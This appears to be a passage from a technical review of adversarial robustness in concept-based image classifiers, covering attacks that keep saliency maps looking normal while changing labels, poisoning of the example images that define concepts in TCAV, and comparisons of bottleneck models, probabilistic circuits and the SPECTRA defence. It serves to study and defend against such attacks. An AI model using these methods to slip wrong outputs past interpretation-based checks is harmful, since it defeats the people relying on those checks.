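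A person or program that only checks whether the map looks normal would accept these pictures, because the highlighted region is still the original object. An agreement check might catch the mismatch. If a picture of a bicycle is labeled "bird", a separate parts detector may still find wheels in the highlighted region. ADV² did not have to fool such a detector.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the attack works because the map is only loosely connected to the classifier. They call this the *prediction-interpretation gap*. To test it, they ran the attack with combinations of label and map that make no sense. In one experiment, the target map was a rectangle or circle in a random place, and the attack still produced the chosen wrong label in 99% to 100% of cases. The table gives the average difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the resulting map and two others.

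| Map | Difference from the random target | Difference from the original map |
|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CAM | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| MASK | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| RTS | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Another experiment used the map of an unrelated picture from a third class as the target. The attack again produced the wrong label every time, with a map similar to the target. If the label and the map depended closely on each other, an attacker could not choose them separately.

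GRAD's maps were the hardest of the four to control, and there is a reason to expect this of maps based on gradients. *Integrated gradients*, a related method, gives each pixel value a share of the change in the output, and the shares must add up to the whole change. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an attack raises the probability of the wrong class by some amount, the absolute shares for that change must total at least as much. This ties the evidence to the label only loosely, because the shares can be spread over many values. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a rise of 0.8 spread evenly over them is about 0.000005 each, which is too small to see on a map.

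Pictures made to fool one mapping method rarely fooled another. The other methods generally produced maps about as abnormal as those for ordinary PGD attacks. Using several methods might therefore help, although the attacker could add all their maps to the loss. Zhang and colleagues also retrained RTS so that its maps for attacked pictures would differ from those for the originals. In their examples, the new maps revealed the attack, while maps for unaltered pictures barely changed.

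In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) look for a single perturbation that works on most pictures, which saves the time of computing a new one for each. They train a generator network to turn random noise into a perturbation that changes the label but preserves the map. They report a high success rate with small changes to the maps on three datasets. The attacker can prepare the perturbation in advance and add it to pictures the generator never saw.

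### Looking for broken rules

In the 2025 position paper *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe search for attacks that make a network's label contradict its concept evidence. They start from rules such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign" and attach a small linear detector for each concept to the hidden layers of a trained network. They then look for the smallest change to a picture that breaks the rule, so that the network detects red and an octagon but doesn't predict a stop sign.

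To follow a gradient, the search needs a number that measures how badly the outputs break the rule. One option is

p(red) · p(octagonal) · (1 − p(stop sign)).

This extends the previous section's penalty for logical rules to several concepts, but the search now increases the penalty. If the two concepts have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, lowering the probability of the label "stop sign" from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the penalty from 0.09 to 0.77. The attacker changes only the picture but needs the gradients of both the label and the concept detectors.

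The paper contains two theorems and no experiments. One theorem shows that ordinary attacks are a special case in which the rule has no concept condition and consists only of "this is a stop sign". The other shows that the outputs that break a rule with concept conditions are a subset of those that change the label. Dankworth and Schwalbe describe this as a smaller search space. The smaller space doesn't make the attack easier, because the nearest picture that changes the label and keeps the concepts is at least as far away as the nearest picture that changes the label, whether or not it keeps the concepts.

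Dankworth and Schwalbe conjecture that the search will be more efficient in practice and that the resulting pictures will be especially useful for retraining. They also suspect that concepts are easier to attack than the logic connecting them to the label. They plan to test these ideas on handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet. They warn that retraining the network could ruin the detectors attached to it.

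An agreement check that enforces the same rule rejects every picture this search finds. If the attack removed the label "stop sign" from a real stop sign, the rejection is correct. Under a different rule, that anything without an octagon is not a stop sign, the search can find a picture that keeps the correct label but loses the octagon, and rejecting that picture is a false alarm. The search is therefore of little use to someone who wants a wrong label accepted, but a defender could use it to measure how small a change triggers a correct rejection or a false alarm.

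### Corrupting the examples that define a concept

Some tools learn a concept from a small set of example images. Brown and Kvinge (2022) attack those images in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, so an attacker may not need to alter the picture that the system classifies.

Their main target is TCAV, a method for measuring how much a concept matters to a class. The user supplies pictures that show the concept, such as striped textures, and others that don't. A linear classifier separates the two sets by the network's internal numbers at some layer, and the direction v from the unstriped side to the striped side stands for "more striped". For a picture of a zebra, TCAV then computes

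∇(output for "zebra") · v.

A positive result means that adding stripes, as the network represents them, would increase its confidence in "zebra". The score for the class averages this result over many pictures.

The attacker changes each striped example by at most 8/255 per pixel value to move the network's activations towards their average for unrelated pictures. This is the feature-copying attack of Sabour and colleagues, with an average as the guide. The direction v then no longer represents stripes. In four layers of one network, the score for stripes and zebras was at least 0.61 with clean or randomly noised examples and at most 0.44 after the attack, whichever layer the attacker targeted.

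In a targeted version, the attacker moves the examples towards a different concept. Brown and Kvinge moved pictures of corgis towards a honeycomb texture, and TCAV then scored corgis as important for recognising honeycombs. Examples altered for one network also lowered the scores on two others with different designs. The attacker also doesn't have to know which tool the user will run, because the same altered examples disrupted a second tool that draws pictures of what a neuron responds to.

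Brown and Kvinge did not test an agreement check, but a check that learns its concept detectors from example images could have the same weakness. If an attacker altered the "stripes" examples so that they no longer represented stripes, the detector might miss the stripes on real zebras, and the check would reject correct labels. If the attacker instead moved the examples towards honeycombs, the check might find "stripes" in a honeycomb and be more likely to accept the label "zebra" for it. Either fault would affect every picture the system receives, without the attacker changing those pictures, and would also affect anyone else who used the same examples. A defender could look for these faults by testing the detectors on separate, trusted pictures.

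## Comparisons of concept-based and ordinary classifiers

Concepts might protect a label even without an agreement check. In a concept bottleneck model, an attacker can change the label only by moving the concept scores, but this doesn't necessarily make an attack harder. Nothing compares the scores with the label afterwards, so the scores don't have to make sense. The attacker can treat the model as a network with a narrow layer in the middle. That layer may discard fragile patterns that an ordinary classifier would use. But the label layer may amplify an attack if it gives large weights to small differences in the scores.

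*Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) reports that bottleneck models withstand weak to moderate attacks on the label better than standard convolutional networks, particularly when the concept part is trained before the label part. Adversarial training generally helped both kinds of model, but by different amounts.

Sequential training should reduce concept leakage, so the result fits the idea that a bottleneck filters out fragile patterns. But the bottleneck may only be hindering the attack, because many bottlenecks squeeze each score into the range from 0 to 1, which can flatten the gradients that a standard attack follows. An advantage that appears only against weaker attacks is consistent with both explanations. Attacking the raw scores before the squeezing step would help to tell them apart.

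The result is compatible with *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, which found that attackers could easily erase or add concepts while keeping the label fixed. A model's concepts can be very unstable even when its label is fairly stable.

### A test on generated pictures

In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to explain such mixed findings with a more controlled comparison. (They are not the group that designed ADV².) Their ordinary classifier is a ResNet-50, and their bottleneck model uses the same pretrained network with its layers frozen. The two models therefore differ only in how they get from internal features to the label.

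The test pictures come from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Partway through, an added component translates the generator's internal features into concepts and back. It represents each concept by two numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". This allows two kinds of change:

- A latent perturbation adds noise of L2 size up to ε to the latent code, and the picture changes smoothly.
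- A concept perturbation picks some concepts at random and swaps the two numbers for each, so that the generator draws a picture with different attributes.

For the birds in CUB, the generator uses 15 of the 112 concepts. The other dataset, RIVAL-10, has about 26,000 pictures in ten classes matched to those of CIFAR-10, with 18 attributes. Zhang and colleagues kept only generated pictures that both classifiers labelled the same way, and treated the shared label as correct. They then measured how often each classifier changed its label:

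| Change to the picture | Birds, ordinary | Birds, bottleneck | RIVAL-10, ordinary | RIVAL-10, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent noise, 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent noise, 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1 concept swapped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 concepts swapped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 concepts swapped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |

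On the bird data, the bottleneck changed its label more often than the ordinary classifier in all nine settings tested, by 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points. After a correction for nine tests, only the difference at five swapped concepts was statistically significant. On RIVAL-10, the two models changed their labels almost equally often.

A changed label isn't always a mistake, because if the generator redraws a bird with a different wing colour, the new picture may show another species. The flip rates therefore include both errors and reasonable label changes, and an agreement check wouldn't be expected to reject the reasonable ones.

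### Certificates and attacks

Random changes don't show what a deliberate attacker could do, so Zhang and colleagues also computed certificates with randomized smoothing, in which the most common label among many noisy versions of a picture wins. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the two leading labels have vote shares p_A and p_B, then no change to the latent code smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

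can change the winner. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.1 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.13. In practice, the shares come from 1,000 noisy versions, so the calculation uses cautious estimates of them.

With σ at 0.1, the smoothed ordinary classifier kept the reference label for 81.7% of the bird pictures, with a mean certified distance of 0.103. The bottleneck kept it for 77.2%, with a mean distance of 0.092. At the lowest noise level, the bottleneck kept the label for slightly more pictures, but its certified distance was still shorter.

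On RIVAL-10, both models had certified distances of about 2.46σ at every noise level. That is close to the most that 1,000 unanimous votes can certify, so this test couldn't have shown a difference between the models even if one were much more robust.

For concept swaps, the certificate is the number of concepts an attacker could swap without changing the predicted label. On the bird images, the mean was below 0.01 for both models, so almost no image had a guarantee against even one swap. On RIVAL-10, the mean ranged from one to about three, again with little difference between the models.

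Zhang and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss through the generator and the bird classifiers together. The table gives the share of labels the attack did not change.

| Space and limit of the attack | Ordinary | Bottleneck | Ordinary, smoothed | Bottleneck, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Latent, 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
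| Concept, 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| Concept, 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The bottleneck resisted latent-space attacks better and concept-space attacks worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck changes where a model is sensitive but does not make it uniformly more robust. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because every percentage is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test on only 200 pictures. The 3-point gap in the last row would then be a difference of six pictures. The 15.5-point gap under the stronger latent attack is much harder to attribute to chance.

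That large gap is also odd because random latent noise changed the bottleneck's label slightly more often than the ordinary classifier's. The bottleneck may therefore resist the attack only because its gradients are less useful to the attacker. Repeating the test with another loss, or with an attack that uses no gradients, would show whether the advantage is real.

The concept-space attack changes what the generator draws, but it doesn't try to make the classifier's own concept scores fit a wrong label, as a joint attack on an agreement check would. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results don't replace standard pixel-space tests and may differ for bottlenecks trained end to end. A pixel attacker can use perturbations that no generator would draw, and a latent distance of 0.03 doesn't correspond to any fixed distance in pixels.

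### The class set can matter more than the bottleneck

To find out why the two datasets gave such different results, Zhang and colleagues added new ImageNet classes to RIVAL-10. Latent noise of 0.3 changed none of the labels with the original ten classes, and under 1% for either model with five dissimilar classes added. With five similar classes added, it changed 10.1% of the ordinary classifier's labels and 6.9% of the bottleneck's.

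Zhang and colleagues infer that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are alike, provided that the concepts are well chosen. But their own results with a different network, DenseNet-161, go the other way. With ten similar classes added and the same noise, the share of changed labels was:

| Network | Ordinary | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 6.7% | 10.0% |

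So the bottleneck helped one network and hurt the other on the same set of classes, but adding similar classes made both models less stable with either network. A concept-based model tested on well-separated classes can therefore appear highly robust for reasons that have little to do with concepts.

The number of concepts had no consistent effect either. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to extend the list from 18 concepts to 27 and then 36. When they swapped ten concepts, the bottleneck changed its label for 5.7%, 9.3% and 3.1% of pictures respectively. The ordinary classifier's rates were 5.8%, 9.4% and 2.7%. Since the ordinary classifier uses no concepts and its rates followed the same pattern, most of the variation probably comes from differences in the generated pictures. The share of concepts swapped also fell as the list grew, from more than half of 18 to just over a quarter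 of 36.

### Neural probabilistic circuits

If an attacker can move some concepts, a model could still try to get the label right by combining the concepts more carefully. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study a bottleneck model of this kind. It predicts attributes, which are concepts with several possible values, such as a colour that can be red, blue or white. A probabilistic circuit, a model from which a computer can calculate probabilities exactly and efficiently, then supplies the probability of each class given each combination of attribute values. The prediction is

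P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a₁ | x) · … · P(a_K | x) · P(y | a)

where the sum runs over every combination a = (a₁, …, a_K).

In their example, a no-entry sign has the attributes red, circle and slash. If the network is 90% sure of red and certain of circle and slash, that combination gets a weight of 0.9. An attack that makes the network 90% sure of blue instead gives the 0.9 weight to "blue, circle, slash". The training data may contain no sign with this combination, so the circuit may give it a low probability of being a no-entry sign.

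The robust variant, RNPC, counts such near misses towards the class they most resemble. Let d be the smallest number of attributes in which the usual combinations of any two classes differ. RNPC assigns to a class every otherwise unused combination within

r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

changes of one of the class's own, where the brackets mean rounding down. If d is 3, then r is 1, and "blue, circle, slash" counts as a no-entry sign. Error-correcting output codes tolerate wrong bits in the same way.

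### What the circuit guarantees

Chen and Zhao prove that the circuit can't amplify an attack, assuming the attributes are independent given the picture. The attack can shift the class probabilities by at most the sum of the shifts it causes in the individual attributes. They measure these shifts by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For example, if an attack shifts each of three attributes by at most 0.1, the class probabilities shift by at most 0.3. A linear label layer has no such limit, because large weights can turn small changes in the scores into a different label.

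The guarantee depends on how well the attribute predictions resist attack. If the attack can shift each of the three attributes by 0.5, the limit is 1.5, which is uninformative because no such shift can exceed 1. The theorem also doesn't show that attributes are harder to change than an ordinary classifier's label.

Another theorem compares the upper limits on the shift for the plain circuit and RNPC. It assumes differential privacy, which here means that randomness in the attribute network keeps its average outputs from changing much when the input changes. With five ten-valued attributes, the limit for the plain circuit is 50,000 times the limit for RNPC. Most of that factor reflects a loose limit rather than a worse model, because the plain circuit's true shift, like RNPC's, can't exceed 1. When Chen and Zhao added noise to meet the assumption approximately, accuracy under attack generally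 fell for both versions, although RNPC stayed ahead.

### How the circuits performed under attack

The experiments used four datasets that Chen and Zhao built to keep the classes apart:

| Dataset | Attributes | Classes | Smallest difference between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits side by side, labelled with their sum | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Five digits side by side, labelled with their sum | 5 | 7 | 5 |
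| Synthetic faces | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Traffic signs | 4 | 4 | 3 |

All four models were at least 98.5% accurate on unaltered pictures. In the main tests, the attacker tried to change one attribute at a time. On the five-digit pictures, with an L-infinity limit of 0.11, the plain circuit's accuracy fell below 40% while RNPC's stayed above 80%. An ordinary concept bottleneck and a model that learns logical rules did worse than both. On the faces, the two circuits performed almost equally well.

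The digit datasets are unusually favourable to this method. Only ten of the 100,000 possible five-digit combinations occur, and no two of them have the same digit in the same position. Each digit alone therefore identifies the combination and its class, so an attacker who changes one digit leaves four that still indicate the correct class. If every combination occurred, changing one digit would change the sum, r would be zero, and RNPC would tolerate no errors.

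Real data may be closer to that case. In the full collection of traffic signs, some classes differ in only one attribute, so Chen and Zhao merged the signs into four broad classes to get a difference of three attributes. Even then, RNPC did no better than the plain circuit, and both models' advantage over the others faded as the perturbations grew. Attacking one attribute also damaged the others. For instance, every diamond-shaped sign in the collection is white, so the network may use the shape to recognise the colour. Training on attacked pictures reduced this side effect and restored the circuits' lead, but that part of the gain is due to adversarial training.

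The attacks pushed attributes towards any wrong value and were not designed to produce a wrong label. Most combinations of wrong values don't correspond to another class. With five digits and r at 2, each of the ten combinations covers 856 possibilities, so together they cover only 8.6% of the total. An attacker who wanted a wrong sum would pick one of the other combinations and push three digits towards it. Attacking more digits without such a target still lowered accuracy, and RNPC's advantage tended to shrink once the number of attacked digits exceeded r.

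Chen and Zhao also suggest increasing r by listing some attributes more than once. This raises the number of differences between classes without adding any evidence. If the same network output supplies every copy of an attribute, a perturbation that changes one copy changes them all.

Another of their tests shows why any measure of stability has to be reported with accuracy. With r set to 5 on the five-digit pictures, every combination counted towards every class, so the model's output did not depend on the picture. This made the model perfectly robust by the measure used in the theorems, but its accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack.

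None of the four models was an ordinary classifier, so the study can't show that concepts make attacks harder. Some of the circuits' advantage over the bottleneck may also come from using a separate small network for each attribute, since the bottleneck used one shared network.

### SPECTRA and the distance of 4,250

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, claims a far larger gain. The paper studies bottlenecks with a linear label layer, where each class's score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Let w_y and w_t be the weights for the correct class and a wrong class, and β the correct class's lead. The smallest change to the concept scores that closes this gap is

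δ = β · (w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖²

and its length is β/‖w_t − w_y‖. If the lead is 2 and the difference between the weights has length 4, the concept scores must move by 0.5.

Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a training-loss term that rewards long distances of this kind. The tests used 15 bird species from CUB and 312 concepts. In the table, λ is the weight of the added term.

| λ | Accuracy | Reported distance |
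|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236.07 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

The abstract reports that the distance rose from 0.46 to over 4,200 and that accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the baseline, but these results come from different models. The model with a distance of about 4,250 lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy, while the one that lost two points had a distance of 14.30.

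The distance is too large to be measured in pixels, because two colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, can be at most about 388 apart in L2 distance. The reported distances are between lists of 312 concept scores, but the number is too large for those as well. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so two lists can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart.

The figure of 4,250 also can't mean that no possible concept scores would change the label. The model is 61.6% accurate across 15 species, so it gives different labels to different pictures. Replacing one picture's concept scores with those of a picture the model labels differently changes the label, and the two sets of scores are at most 17.7 apart. The true smallest distance therefore can't exceed 17.7 for any picture.

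Even 14.30 is hard to believe as an average. A picture's smallest distance can be no greater than its distance from any picture with a different label, and two pictures 14.30 apart must have different scores on at least 205 of the 312 concepts.

The calculation itself may be responsible. Sridhar's algorithm normally uses a formula that tries to set the wrong class's lead over each of the 14 other classes to an exact value, but an attacker only needs to make each lead large enough. For example, if the two requirements are δ₁ ≥ 1 and δ₁ + 0.001·δ₂ ≥ 2, the change (2, 0) meets both and has length 2. Meeting both exactly takes (1, 1000), which is about 500 times as long. Training that rewards a large result from this formula could therefore produce enormous numbers without removing the short attack.

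Sridhar argues that a longer concept distance also means a longer pixel distance. If the concept scores change by at most L for each unit of change in the pixels, then moving the scores by s takes a pixel change of at least s/L. This bound is correct, but the paper doesn't report L, and training can change it. A stronger theorem in the paper implies that a larger concept change always needs a larger pixel change, which is false in general. Suppose one concept score moves by 0.1 per unit of pixel change and another by 1. Moving the first by 0.1 takes a pixel change of 1, while moving the second by 0.5 takes a pixel change of only 0.5.

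The direct evidence from pixel attacks is two altered bird pictures that fooled the undefended model but not the SPECTRA model. Sridhar gives no success rates or perturbation sizes for pixel attacks across a test set. The figure of 4,250 therefore does not support the claim that checking concepts makes attacks ten times harder.

### Parts, prototypes and several sensors

In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Sitawarin and colleagues combine a network that divides an object into parts with a small classifier that labels the object from those parts. They found these models more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50 when both had adversarial training, so the difference isn't due to only one of them having had that training. However, the part-based models also learned from outlines of the parts, which contain much more information than a single label per picture. The improvement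 may come from the outlines rather than from classifying by parts.

A later comparison was less favourable to concept-based classifiers. PixPNet classifies an image by comparing small regions of it with learned examples of parts, called prototypes. When Zhang and colleagues added latent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to generated bird images, PixPNet changed its label for 28.7% of them, compared with 24.0% for an ordinary ResNet.

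*Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that concept bottlenecks are safer than prototype networks against tampering, because labelled concepts restrict what a bottleneck can learn, while someone who tampers with a prototype network can manipulate its prototypes. Named concepts should also make backdoors, hidden triggers planted during training, easier to discover. Backdoors are still possible, though, and Sinha and Zhang describe one whose trigger is a particular set of concepts. Neither argument is about how large a perturbation an attacker needs at test time.

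Another line of work keeps an ordinary classifier and uses concepts to correct it. Chen and Zhao trace this approach to *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel et al., 2021) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang et al., 2022). Extra networks detect features such as a sign's shape, and weighted rules combine their outputs with the classifier's label. One tool for combining them is a Markov logic network, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of the total weight of the rules the answer satisfies.

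Suppose an attack makes the classifier favour "speed limit" over "stop" with a weight of 2. An octagon sensor and a text sensor each support "stop" with a weight of 1.5, so "stop" wins by 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. If the attacker also keeps the octagon sensor from detecting anything, "speed limit" wins by 0.5. The attacker therefore has to fool the classifier and only one of the two sensors.

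Smoothing can give each sensor a guaranteed range of outputs for perturbations up to a certain size. If the final label is the same for every combination of outputs within those ranges, no perturbation up to that size can change it. This certificate covers joint attacks because it assumes every sensor can reach its worst output at once. That assumption leaves out any conflict between the pixel changes that would fool different sensors, so the certified gain has to come from redundancy. Later systems include COLEP (2024), by Kang and colleagues, which uses probabilistic circuits and returns a set of plausible labels instead of one.

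### Isolating the effect of concepts

Training three models on the same pictures and classes would show whether the bottleneck itself helps: an ordinary classifier, the same network with concept prediction as an extra task, and a bottleneck that computes the label only from the concepts. Comparing the first two would measure the value of the concept labels, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of forcing the label to depend on the concepts. Training each model both with and without attacked pictures would separate out the effect of adversarial training, which already explains part of the circuits' results on traffic signs.

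The attacks would have to target the label directly in pixel space, with the usual tests for a failed search, and the models should have similar accuracy on unaltered pictures. Zhang and colleagues come closest to this comparison in their choice of models, because their two classifiers use the same frozen features and the same classes. However, that design can't measure how concept labels affect the training of the whole network. Testing an agreement check would require a fourth model, the extra-task network with an option to refuse. A joint attack on it would show how much of any extra distance comes from the refusal.
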